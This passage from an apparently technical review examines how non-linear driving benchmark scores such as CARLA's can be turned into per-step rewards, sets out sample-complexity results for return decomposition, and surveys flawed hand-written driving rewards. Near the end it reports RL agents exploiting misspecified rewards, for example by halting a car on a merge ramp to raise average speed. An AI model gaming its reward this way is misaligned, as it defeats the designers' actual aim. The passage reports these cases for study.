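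Setting γ to 1 removes the error, but the agent must then estimate its rewards over the whole remaining route, and such estimates are noisier. Dividing each reward by its discount weight also restores the sum, but after 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99 this means multiplying the reward by about 23,000.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, build the discount into the memory instead. Their augmented state contains a quantity c, called the stock, which changes with each reward r:

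new c = (c + r)/γ

Dividing by γ at every step keeps past rewards in the right proportion to future ones, which the agent has yet to discount. The stock can hold several totals at once, such as progress and infractions. Suppose the score is the expected value of some function f of the discounted return, plus any starting stock. Theorem 20 of the paper turns this score into an ordinary reward:

α·f(new c) − f(c) + (1 − α)·f(0)

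Here α is the discount factor that the agent uses with the new reward. The construction requires that f(γc) = α·f(c) + (1 − α)·f(0) for every c. In other words, multiplying the totals by γ must multiply the score's difference from f(0) by α. The distance to a target meets this condition with α = γ, and the squared distance does so with α = γ². The new rewards must also have bounded averages, and if episodes can go on forever, f must not be arbitrarily steep.

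Without discounting, every f meets the condition with α = 1, and the reward is again the change in the running score. With discounting, CARLA's formulas fail the condition. For example, suppose γ = 0.5, chosen for simple arithmetic, and each collision multiplies the score by 0.6, as in version 2.0. Halving the totals of a clean drive halves its score. Halving the totals of a drive with two collisions halves the progress but also removes one collision, so the score falls only to 83% of the original.

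By the same theorem, no reward on the stock-augmented state can reproduce a score that is not the expected value of some function of the return, or one that fails the shrinking condition. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that storing the discounted total and the current discount weight separately in memory would remove the need for the shrinking condition.

The starting stock can also serve as an instruction. Suppose an agent receives 1 for each apple it collects, and its score falls as its stock gets further from zero. It will collect three apples if it starts with a stock of −3 and two if it starts with −2. In the video game Pong, Ávila Pires and colleagues trained one agent that could reach various final scores on request.

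### The cost of a larger state

A larger state gives the agent more to learn. It may have to learn separately how to handle the same junction after no collisions, after one and after two. *AETDICE* points out that the augmented state space is usually continuous even when the original one is finite, because running totals can take any value. This rules out methods that list every state.

The memory also has to keep working after training. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent that acts on its running totals still needs its reward once deployed, unlike an ordinary agent. In a video game, the reward remains available. A robot's training reward may depend on motion-capture cameras or a simulator's internal variables, which are unavailable once the robot is in use.

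The example has two steps and two kinds of reward, and the score is the lower of the two totals. The first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and in the second step the agent chooses between the same two pairs. An agent that remembers the first pair chooses the other one and always scores 4. Without that memory, it chooses the same pair again half the time and scores 0, so it averages 2.

A learned model that predicts the reward is a poor substitute for the true reward here, because it predicts the average first payment, (2, 2), whichever payment occurred. An agent that trained on true rewards and switches to these predictions still averages 2. If there is also a safe route that always pays (3, 3), an agent without true rewards should take it and score 3. Vamplew and Foale conclude that if the true rewards will be missing after deployment, the agent should train with the predicted ones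 from the start.

A real car can detect a collision, but other infractions are harder to record. If the car runs a red light because its camera missed the light, it will not log the infraction. This matters more under CARLA's version 2.1, where the car needs the record on the road because the best action depends on past infractions. Under version 2.0 the best action does not depend on them, so an engineer could use the record only to calculate rewards during training and leave it out of the car.

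### Average-based scores need more than memory

Memory of the current drive cannot repair the coin-flip example, in which two roads each score 0.27 and a random choice between them scores 0.36. The score depends on averages over many drives, so a single drive has no running score.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also study a more powerful method, distributional dynamic programming. Ordinary dynamic programming works backwards from the end of an episode and stores the expected return for each state. The distributional version stores the probability distribution of returns for each combination of state and stock, and picks actions by applying the score to that distribution.

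For this to work, the score must be indifferent to mixtures, meaning that if one policy does at least as well as another from every starting point, it must also do at least as well when the starting point is random. The coin-flip score breaks this rule. Suppose there are two starting points, each with a choice between the slow and the fast road. A policy that takes the slow road from both scores 0.27 from each starting point. A policy that takes the slow road from one and the fast road from the other also scores 0.27 from each. But if the starting point is random, with equal probabilities, the first policy still scores 0.27 while the second scores 0.36. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that whenever a score breaks the rule, choosing the best-looking action at each step gives a worse result than the best policy in some environment.

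The distributional method can still optimise some scores that depend on the whole distribution of returns. An example is the score that equals 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. No ordinary reward expresses this score, but the method can optimise it when episodes have a fixed maximum length and there is no discounting.

Another is conditional value-at-risk, the average return over the worst share of drives, such as the worst 5%. For a fixed threshold, the agent minimises its average shortfall below it, and each drive's shortfall can be computed from that drive alone. An outer search then finds the right threshold.

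Memory can also help when the average is taken over time within one long episode. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study an agent that must maximize its reward while keeping its long-run average cost within a limit. Their augmented state records the excess, which is how far the total cost so far is above what the limit allows. Each further violation brings a penalty that grows with the excess, up to a fixed maximum rate. The penalties telescope, so the agent's total is its original reward minus a penalty for the final excess.

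For environments with a finite number of states, Yu and colleagues prove that the lost reward and the total violation both grow roughly as √T over T steps, so their per-step averages shrink towards zero.

The coin-flip example would change in the same way if the car remembered its previous drives. It could alternate between the slow and the fast road and approach a score of 0.36 without tossing a coin. The series of drives would then be a single trajectory, with a running score calculated from the averages so far. But one training episode would have to cover many drives, and after hundreds of drives, one more would barely change the averages.

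### Re-weighting a vector reward at every update

A more practical approach to average-based scores is to keep the rewards separate and follow the gradient of the combined score. Let J₁, …, Jₖ be the expected returns of k rewards and f the function that combines them. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient of the score with respect to the policy's parameters is

∇f(J₁, …, Jₖ) = w₁·∇J₁ + … + wₖ·∇Jₖ

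where each weight wᵢ is the rate at which the score changes with Jᵢ. At any given moment, the agent is therefore improving an ordinary weighted sum of rewards. After each update, the algorithm estimates the returns again and recalculates the weights.

In the coin-flip example, let p be the probability of taking the slow road. The share of clean drives is A = 0.3 + 0.6p, the time share is b = 0.1 + 0.6p, and the score is A × (1 − b). At p = 0.8, the weight on a clean finish is 1 − b = 0.42 and the weight on time is −A = −0.78. Time matters more, so the update shifts the policy towards the fast road. At p = 0.2, the weights are 0.78 and −0.42, so the update shifts the policy towards the slow road. At p = 0.5, the weights balance and the score reaches its maximum of 0.36. Small enough updates let the agent settle near this mix instead of jumping from one road to the other.

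Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal analyse this method for concave scores in *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021). The Bellman equation holds for each reward separately, though not for the combined score, so an algorithm can estimate how much an action improves each return and add up the estimates using the current weights.

The weights depend on the true returns, and estimating those returns from a batch of drives can bias the weights. For example, the network-control score contains the logarithm of throughput, so the weight on throughput is 1 divided by its average. If the true average is 10 and the estimates are 8 and 12 equally often, the average estimate is correct, but the average weight is 0.104 instead of 0.100. The DAI driving score mostly avoids this bias, because the weights in a product of two averages are linear in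 those averages. They are unbiased if the algorithm estimates them from separate drives.

Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much the bias increases the number of samples needed. To come within ε of the best score, the method of Bai and colleagues needs a number of samples that grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. Ganesh and Aggarwal reduce this growth to 1/ε², the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning, so halving the error takes only four times as many.

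They do this by varying the batch size at random. Most batches are small, and an occasional large one corrects the estimate, so the bias is as low as if every batch were large. If the score is smooth enough, as the logarithm of a return is when the return stays away from zero, their basic algorithm reaches the faster rate without this correction.

These guarantees, like that of Zahavy and colleagues, require a concave score. For the full DAI score, following the gradient may lead to a policy that no small change improves, even though a better policy exists. The engineer must also know the score's formula and have a separate reward for each quantity in it. LR4GPM also uses a vector reward, but it learns both the rewards and the function that combines them.

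*AETDICE* combines memory with separate rewards and learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour. It uses telescoping to handle non-linearity within a trajectory, and it handles non-linearity across averages by optimising how often the policy visits each augmented state.

In one test, a taxi serves two groups of passengers. When the score applies to each trajectory, the taxi serves both groups in every episode, switching to the second after it has served the first several times. When the score applies to the averages, the taxi serves only one group per episode, chosen at random, and its actions don't depend on which passengers it has already served.

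The numerical gains can be small. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot moves in two perpendicular directions, and the trajectory-level score strongly favours committing to one of them. A standard algorithm with the added memory scored 1,251. Training on the better direction alone scored 1,221, and a version of *AETDICE*'s own optimiser aimed at the same trajectory-level score reached 1,067. A weighted sum does well here because putting all the weight on one direction also trains the robot to commit to it.

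### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on an older dispute about whether a single reward is enough for any goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum over time of a single numerical reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They argued that one reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They preferred a general method to separate methods for multiple objectives or risk, because solving the general problem also solves the special cases.

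Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a goal must satisfy for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over probability distributions of histories, and state five axioms:

- Completeness: any two distributions are comparable, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
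- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

A per-step reward expresses the goal if and only if all five conditions hold. Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor vary from step to step, so their result is more permissive than the usual model with a fixed γ.

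The first four axioms, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, already guarantee a reward that depends on the full history. This reward is the change in utility at each step, which is the telescoping reward from the start of this section. The fifth axiom makes the memory unnecessary.

CARLA's score breaks the fifth axiom. A car that has made no progress along the route scores 0 whether or not it has hit another vehicle. If the same clean half of the route is added before both histories, the version 2.0 scores become 50 without the collision and 30 with it. Adding that half creates a preference between two histories that were tied, which no multiplying factor can do. The DAI score breaks independence instead.

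Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a limit on an average cost can break both independence and continuity. Suppose a fleet should drive as fast as possible while at least 95% of its trips end without a collision. A fast policy that crashes on 10% of trips violates the limit, so it ranks below a slow, safe one. But if a policy that never crashes takes over half of each policy's trips, both resulting fleets meet the limit and the faster one ranks higher.

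Their treatment of risk is less convincing. They consider a goal that subtracts a penalty for variance from the average return, trace the difficulty to the fifth axiom and propose adding memory to solve it. Memory does help the agent in their example, but a variance penalty also violates independence. With a penalty of four times the variance, a certain return of 1 is better than a certain return of 0. If each option is mixed equally with a certain 0, the first becomes a coin flip between 1 and 0, worth 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, while the second is still worth 0. This reverses the preference, so no reward expresses this goal in general, even with full memory.

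Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute the claim that one number can stand for several objectives. A weighted sum can miss good compromises whatever the weights, and no single number can represent a strict priority such as safety before speed. They also argue that vector rewards are the more general case, since a single reward is a vector with one entry. A self-driving car has to trade off travel time, energy use and harm to people, animals and property, probably in a non-linear way. Separate rewards would let its engineers change the trade-off later and explain, after an accident, which objective was sacrificed.

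The objection to weighted sums is correct, but it does not apply to all scalar rewards. With memory, a scalar reward can express any trajectory-level score, however non-linear. The stronger arguments for vector rewards concern scores based on averages, strict priorities and trade-offs that may change. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a scalar reward might develop several internal objectives, as evolution produced animals that feel both hunger and pain, but they think it is more practical to design the objectives explicitly.

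David Abel, a co-author of the paper on the axioms, returned to the subject in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024). This later paper calls the reward hypothesis a dogma but adds that it hardly deserves the name, because it has guided much successful research. It recommends continuing to use rewards while staying aware of what the axioms exclude. The independence axiom excludes some common attitudes to risk, and the completeness axiom excludes goals whose parts have no common measure, as some philosophers believe of happiness and justice. A benchmark has to supply a common measure to produce a score. In version 2.1 of CARLA's score, for example, hitting a pedestrian counts as much as running two and a half red lights.

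## Proofs about recovering per-step rewards from whole-episode scores

A telescoping reward requires a running score at every step. Many datasets contain less: the states and actions of each episode, and a single score at the end. Return decomposition tries to recover per-step rewards from such data by regression. It chooses a reward function r whose sum over each recorded trajectory comes close to that trajectory's score. For n trajectories of H steps with scores Y₁, …, Yₙ, the squared loss is

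L(r) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Σₕ r(sₕ, aₕ))²

where the inner sum runs over the steps of trajectory i. H is called the horizon.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) treats each trajectory as a noisy linear equation. The unknowns are the rewards for each state-action pair, and the coefficients count how often each pair occurs. For example, if a trajectory with three cruising steps and one lane change scores 10, and another with two of each scores 8, then each cruising step is worth 3 and each lane change is worth 1. With noisy scores, the algorithm needs more equations than unknowns and takes the least-squares solution.

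Computing the loss is slow on long trajectories because each score requires a pass over every step. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) instead estimates the sum of per-step rewards from a random subset of steps. The resulting loss equals the full loss plus the variance of that estimate, so minimizing it encourages rewards that vary little within a trajectory. Practical algorithms such as RUDDER use neural networks to divide the score among steps.

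If the score is not a sum of per-step rewards, the regression still returns rewards, but they cannot match every score. In the two-leg route, where the four outcomes score 100, 50, 60 and 30, the best fit to equal numbers of each gives totals of 95, 55, 65 and 25. In this fit, the second leg is worth 40 points, midway between its true values of 50 after a clean first leg and 30 otherwise. The fit also depends on the mix of recorded drives. If nine in ten have a clean first leg, and half the cars finish in either case, the second leg's fitted value rises to 48.

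### The data cost when the score is a sum

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how much data the regression needs when the score is the sum of per-step rewards. The algorithm is offline, meaning it learns only from a fixed dataset. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1, and each trajectory has one label between 0 and H, which may be noisy but equals the true total on average.

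Their algorithm fits the reward and a value function together. Among the pairs that agree with the data, it prefers one that is pessimistic about the current policy, then shifts the policy towards the actions that still look good. To come within ε of the best expected return, it needs about

C·H⁴/ε²

trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors. C measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often the data do. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² in general. For data with a reward at every step, the known lower bound is of order H³/ε². At these rates, doubling the horizon takes 16 times as many trajectories with one score each, and 8 times as many with per-step rewards.

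The dataset doesn't need to contain the best trajectory, because a policy can combine good parts of different drives. The average error of the fitted totals for a new policy is at most √(H·C) times their root-mean-square error on the recorded trajectories. In a chain of 20 random choices between two actions, C is at most 2, even though each complete trajectory has a probability of less than one in a million.

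The lower bound comes from such a chain. At every step, one action is better by a small amount Δ. The label is H with probability equal to the true total divided by H, and 0 otherwise. Changing one action shifts that probability by only Δ/H, and detecting this takes about H²/Δ² drives. A policy that chooses wrongly on a fixed share of the steps loses roughly H·Δ. Setting this loss equal to ε gives Δ = ε/H, so the number of drives needed is about H⁴/ε².

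Nothing in the chain requires exploration or an estimate of uncertain transitions, so Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H to the compression of H rewards into one label. The rate also depends heavily on the noise in that label. A label of 0 or H has a variance of about H²/4. If each step independently gave a reward of 0 or 1 and the label were their sum, the variance would be about H/4, and the same argument would give H³/ε². With exact labels, H + 1 suitable trajectories would determine every reward difference in the chain. A simulator that computes a score from its own record produces exact labels, so the H⁴ rate is too pessimistic for it.

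*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive feedback m times per episode, a setting between per-step rewards and a single whole-episode score. When the feedback is the sum of the rewards in each segment, with independent noise at every step, using more segments barely helps in the worst case. One reason is that if the agent repeats the same action H times, the total divided by H is as good an estimate of that action's reward as the average of H separate readings.

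With a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each segment, using more segments helps a lot. The loss during learning contains a factor of exp(H·r/(2m)), where r is the largest possible reward per step. For H = 20 and r = 1, this is about 22,000 with one verdict per episode and 12 with four. Long segments tend to have extreme totals, so the verdict is almost always the same and carries little information. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same contrast in large state spaces where rewards are linear in known features. In their analysis, choosing the cuts to suit the drive is not substantially better than using equal segments.

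### Preferences between pairs of trajectories

Ren and Xie extend their result to data in which a judge only states which of two trajectories is better. They assume the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which the judge prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−γ·(R₁ − R₂)))

where R₁ and R₂ are the true totals and γ measures how decisive the judge is. A logistic loss replaces the squared loss, and the leading rate is again H⁴/ε². Comparisons reveal only differences between totals, but a constant added to every total does not change which policy is best.

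The equal rate depends on treating the judge as fixed. The guarantee also contains a constant that grows roughly exponentially with γ·H, for the same reason as with thumbs-up verdicts. At γ = 1 and H = 20, this constant multiplies the required number of comparisons by about a billion. The guarantee is an upper bound, so fewer comparisons may be enough, but it does not show that comparisons are as good as scores on long episodes.

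### When the agent collects its own data

An online agent can choose its own drives, so it can fill gaps in the data, but it also has to explore. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs about C′·H³/ε² episodes, times a term for the complexity of the functions it fits. C′ describes how well a single dataset could cover everything that any policy might do. The paper scales the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. On that scale Ren and Xie's offline rate would be H²/ε², so the two exponents are not directly comparable. According to the paper, the algorithm needs about H times as many episodes as a comparable algorithm with per-step rewards.

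The algorithm is optimistic, meaning that among the rewards and value functions that fit the data, it favours those that predict the highest return. In each round, it tests this prediction by following the resulting policy for one step before switching to a fixed reference policy, then repeats this with two steps, and so on up to H.

Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward first and exploring afterwards can fail completely. A wrong reward can keep leading the agent to places where the scores don't reflect the error, so more episodes do not help. The reward and the value function therefore have to be fitted together.

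Some problems are hard even when the score is the sum of only two rewards. In one family of two-step problems, the reward depends on d unknown parameters. About d²/ε² episodes are enough if the learner sees the reward at each step, but the number needed grows exponentially in d if it sees only the total. This is consistent with the general guarantee because C′ can also be exponentially large.

### A product in which every stage must succeed

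Ren and Xie also consider scores that combine the per-step rewards through a known non-linear function. The regression then compares each label with the combined score instead of the sum. Their main negative result is for a product of zeros and ones, which equals 1 only if every stage succeeds.

Take a chain of H stages with two actions each, of which one succeeds and the other fails. The recorded drives choose at random. The best policy scores 1, but for any learning method there is a version of the chain in which the expected shortfall is at least

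¼ · (1 − n·2^(1−H))

after n drives. For H = 20 and n = 100,000, the term n·2^(1−H) is 100,000/524,288 = 0.191, so the shortfall is at least 0.809/4, or about 0.20. Getting below 0.125 takes more than 2¹⁸ = 262,144 drives. With 40 stages, it takes more than 270 billion.

The bound understates the difficulty. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences of actions, and the chance that 100,000 random drives include the correct one is about 9%. If they don't, every label is 0, and the data only rule out the sequences already tried. Averaged over all versions of the chain, no method can have an expected shortfall much below 0.91. With feedback at every stage, a single drive would reveal the correct sequence, because a failed action means the other one is correct.

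The data in this example contain both actions at every stage, but almost never the combination that produces a different score. Exact labels help when the score is a sum, but not here, where the labels already contain no noise. Coverage of individual actions does not help either, since C is still only 2.

### Which non-linear scores are learnable

Ren and Xie use two coefficients to distinguish learnable scores from unlearnable ones. One, κ, measures how much information the final score loses. For each pair of candidate rewards, they compare the step-by-step difference between the rewards with the difference between the scores they predict for the recorded trajectories, and κ is the value for the worst pair. It is large when very different rewards predict almost the same scores. In the 20-stage chain, κ is at least 10 million.

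The coefficient χ measures a loss that occurs during planning. To judge an action, the algorithm combines its immediate reward with the value of what follows. Adding the two leaves a difference in the immediate reward unchanged, so χ = 1, but multiplying them scales that difference by the value of what follows. If 19 stages remain and each succeeds with probability 0.9, that value is 0.135, and the squared difference shrinks by a factor of about 55.

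When both coefficients are moderate, a version of the algorithm needs a number of trajectories that grows only polynomially with H. This result also requires the score's value from any step onwards to be a smooth linear function of its value from the next step, with a slope between 0 and 1. Neither the maximum of the rewards nor a score that discards everything after the first failure meets this condition. Ren and Xie illustrate the second case with ten-step episodes. Rewards of 1, 1 and −1, after which nothing counts, add up to 1, as do ten rewards of 0.1, so an early disaster gets the same label as slow, steady progress.

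### How far this applies to driving scores

A single moment off the road sets the PDM score to 0, as a single failure does to the all-success product, whereas CARLA's penalties only lower the score. To show how much this matters, the table compares two rewards for the 20-stage chain, one of them correct, that differ at a single stage. It gives the squared difference between the rewards divided by the mean squared difference between the scores they predict.

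| Recorded drives | A failure sets the score to 0 | A failure multiplies the score by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail at half of the stages | 524,288 | 1,522 |
| Fail at 5% of the stages | 2.7 | 1.9 |

Partial penalties help, but data from competent drivers helps much more. The exponential bound relies on data in which about one drive in a million succeeds, while a driver who fails at 5% of the stages completes all 20 on 36% of drives. κ can be far larger than these figures, because it is set by the worst pair of candidates, including pairs in which both are badly wrong. However, competent drivers make few of the mistakes whose effect on the score the regression has to estimate.

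Exact partial penalties can also be transformed simply into sums. Under version 2.0 of CARLA's score, the logarithm of the penalty is a sum over infractions. Under version 2.1, route completion divided by the driving score equals 1 plus the weighted count of infractions. Ordinary regression on these quantities can recover the penalty for each kind of infraction from a modest number of varied drives. The engineer must convert the result back into the driving score before training, because policies can rank differently by average logarithm than by average driving score.

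Ren and Xie's positive result does not directly cover the full driving score, even under version 2.0. The value of progress made now depends on later penalties, and a single number for the rest of the drive does not record those penalties separately. The result applies even less to the DAI score, which is not defined for a single trajectory.

Most driving benchmarks, however, report penalties separately, so nobody has to infer them from a total. CARLA's results file lists each infraction by type, gives the coordinates of a red-light violation, and reports route completion, penalty and driving score separately. NAVSIM's scorer also produces separate subscores. An engineer with access to these records can calculate the running score and use the telescoping reward. The theorems on how much data is needed matter more when only the total is available, as when a passenger gives a whole trip one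 rating.

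## Hand-written driving rewards: surveys and controlled comparisons

Most published driving agents learn neither from a running score nor from a reward that an algorithm has fitted to one. Engineers write the reward by hand, usually as a weighted sum of terms for speed, lane position, collisions and so on, and adjust the weights until the car drives acceptably. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined such rewards from 19 publications. They studied ten of these closely, writing to the researchers for missing details, and applied eight sanity checks:

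| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 rewards contain shaping terms |
| 2. Order of preference | Drives that the reward ranks the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 give a crash halfway along the route a higher return than staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving still beats staying parked | 9 of 9 tolerate more crashes than drunk teenage drivers have |
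| 4. Loopholes | Bad habits that earn reward | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that the reward ignores | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Outcomes that the reward counts twice | No count given |
| 7. Trial and error | Tuning the reward until a particular agent performs well | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, step length or end of an episode | 9 of 10 |

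Failing any of the first five checks points to a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last three is only a warning. The samples are small, and some results depend on judgement. Knox and colleagues, for instance, looked for missing attributes using their own list of eight, which includes fuel use, wear on the vehicle and effects on people outside it, and few rewards would cover all eight.

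Reward shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, so that the agent learns faster. It becomes unsafe when the added rewards change which policies are best. One of the surveyed rewards penalises every lane change, which discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Another, the subtle loophole in the table, made a racing car keep to the middle of the track when a different line would have been better.

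In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of reward shaping is safe: adding γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the best policies unchanged. This works because the intermediate terms cancel when the discounted additions are summed. Eight of the ten closely studied publications used shaping, but none of them separated it from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

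### The crash rate at which driving beats staying parked

The risk-tolerance check compares three outcomes: a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash at the halfway point, and a car that stays parked. Let G be the undiscounted return of each outcome and p the share of trips that succeed. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash) = G(parked)

Knox and colleagues work this out for a reward that Isele and colleagues used in 2018 to teach a car to cross junctions. The car loses 0.01 at every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful turn takes 4 seconds and covers 20 metres, and that a parked car stays put until the 20-second time limit.

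- Success: 20 steps cost 0.2 and arrival earns 1, for a return of 0.8.
- Crash: 10 steps cost 0.1 and the collision costs 10, for a return of −10.1.
- Parked: 100 steps cost 1, for a return of −1.

Solving for p gives 9.1/10.9 = 0.835. Driving therefore has the higher return as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in six, or roughly once every 0.11 km. Discounting with γ = 0.99 per step raises p only to about 0.87.

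This reward is one of only two in the group that give a parked car a higher return than a certain crash. The other, from a system called LeTS-Drive, has a collision penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed. It is the most cautious of the nine, and it still favours driving at one crash per 1.02 km. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that. (The preprint prints a crash return of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, which leaves out the speed term. The full formula gives about −2,342, and this does lead to 1.02 km.)

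The remaining seven rewards fail by wide margins. The reward from the original 2017 CARLA paper gives 1 point per metre of progress and, on Knox and colleagues' reading, subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, which is equivalent to a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route then earns 501 points, while a parked car earns 0. The crash also ends the episode, but the lost future progress doesn't make crashing worse than staying parked, because a parked car makes no progress either.

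The junction reward would need a collision penalty of roughly 180,000, instead of 10, to match the estimate for drunk teenagers of about 2,000 km per crash. But an untrained car crashes constantly, so under such a penalty it would learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, or starting from a policy that can already drive. They leave testing whether this is practical to future work.

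CARLA's driving score also fails the order-of-preference check. A parked car scores 0, the lowest possible score, so a car that makes any progress scores higher however many people it hits. The PDM score ranks a crash (0) below a parked car in a clear scene (0.583), but driving still scores higher on average than parking if fewer than about 42% of scenes end in a crash and the rest are perfect. A benchmark can reasonably assume that the car has to drive, but a reward that ranks policies exactly as the driving score does will fail this check.

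Hand-weighted sums with low collision penalties are still in use. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds up terms for distance, speed, lane position and the end of the episode. Each unit of distance adds 1 and a crash subtracts 40. If the unit is a metre, a car that crashes after more than 40 metres gets a higher reward than one that stays parked. At 80 km/h, a car covers 40 metres in under two seconds.

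### Sums, priorities and context

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, by Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), sorts reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the reviewed rewards simply add up their terms, and many others use weights that engineers tuned by hand. Nine of the reviewed rewards leave out comfort. The simplest safety term subtracts the same amount for every collision, whether the car scrapes something at low speed or hits a pedestrian at high speed. None of the rewards adapts to context, such as whether the car is on a city street or a motorway.

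The size of each term in a plain sum already acts as a weight, although the review treats plain sums as worse than weighted ones. A reward of −10 for a collision and 1 for arrival sets a trade-off even without explicit weights. The more serious objection is that a fixed trade-off does not enforce a priority. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind an obstacle. If every second of waiting carries a penalty, a long enough wait is penalized more than a collision, and the car gets a higher total reward by driving into the obstacle.

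They suggest two remedies, rulebooks and reward machines. A rulebook ranks rules by priority, without weights, and evaluates a trajectory by which rules it breaks. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that in general no single per-step reward can express a strict priority, so an agent that follows a rulebook needs a different kind of learning algorithm. A reward machine switches between rewards as the situation changes, for example when the car enters a junction. It has to track which stage the drive has reached, so it is a form of augmented state.

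Knox and colleagues consider expressing every outcome in money, so that the reward terms need no weights. Some of the prices already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death. Monetary costs add up over a drive, so a per-step reward could express such an objective exactly. That reward would still not reproduce CARLA's driving score, because how much a collision lowers the score depends on earlier collisions and later progress.

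### How people design rewards

The eight teams that told Knox and colleagues about their process had all trained an agent, watched it drive, adjusted the reward and tried again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They trained agents with a range of rewards and ranked each reward by how well the resulting policies performed on the task's true metric. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the learning algorithm, the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones. A reward tuned with one algorithm may therefore be a poor choice for another. Tuning also biases comparisons between algorithms in favour of the one the engineer used while tuning.

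Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people designing rewards and again found overfitting. The participants typically scored each state-action pair on its own by how good it seemed. But the agent maximises the total reward, so a reward can look sensible at every step and still encourage the wrong behaviour overall. An example from driving is a reward that gives full marks for standing still at a red light.

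Comparing whole trajectories can catch such errors before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani et al., 2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of sampled trajectories agrees with a person's. It extends Knox and colleagues' comparison between crashing and staying parked to many comparisons, and it does not require a known true reward.

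Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people, who chose between rewards for a small simulated world in which an agent must find water before it can eat. With the coefficient, they chose rewards that led to good policies 41% more often and reported a mental workload 1.5 times lower. Nine of the 11 preferred having it. The differences were statistically significant, but the group was small and the task much simpler than driving. A reward may also match people's preferences on the sampled trajectories but not on others that the agent discovers during training. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the idea to people who write and adjust their own rewards, and uses the coefficient as a training objective for learned rewards.

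Some faults in a reward appear only once the agent is capable enough to exploit them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt showed this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), partly with simulated traffic. In one experiment, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The true aim was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small neural networks merged normally, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast. For example, if nine cars travel at 30 metres per second and one stands still, the average speed is 27, which is higher than if all ten travel at 25, even though the stationary car never arrives.

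### A reward based on route completion

More recent experiments in CARLA also show a hand-written reward failing as training scales up, but for a different reason. Jaeger and colleagues wanted to train with more data, and they compared Roach's reward with a simpler one of their own:

rₜ = RCₜ × (product of soft penalties) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in step t. The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1:

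- Driving on the pavement or against oncoming traffic: 0.
- Distance from the lane centre: from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking, except at junctions.
- Speeding: from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it.
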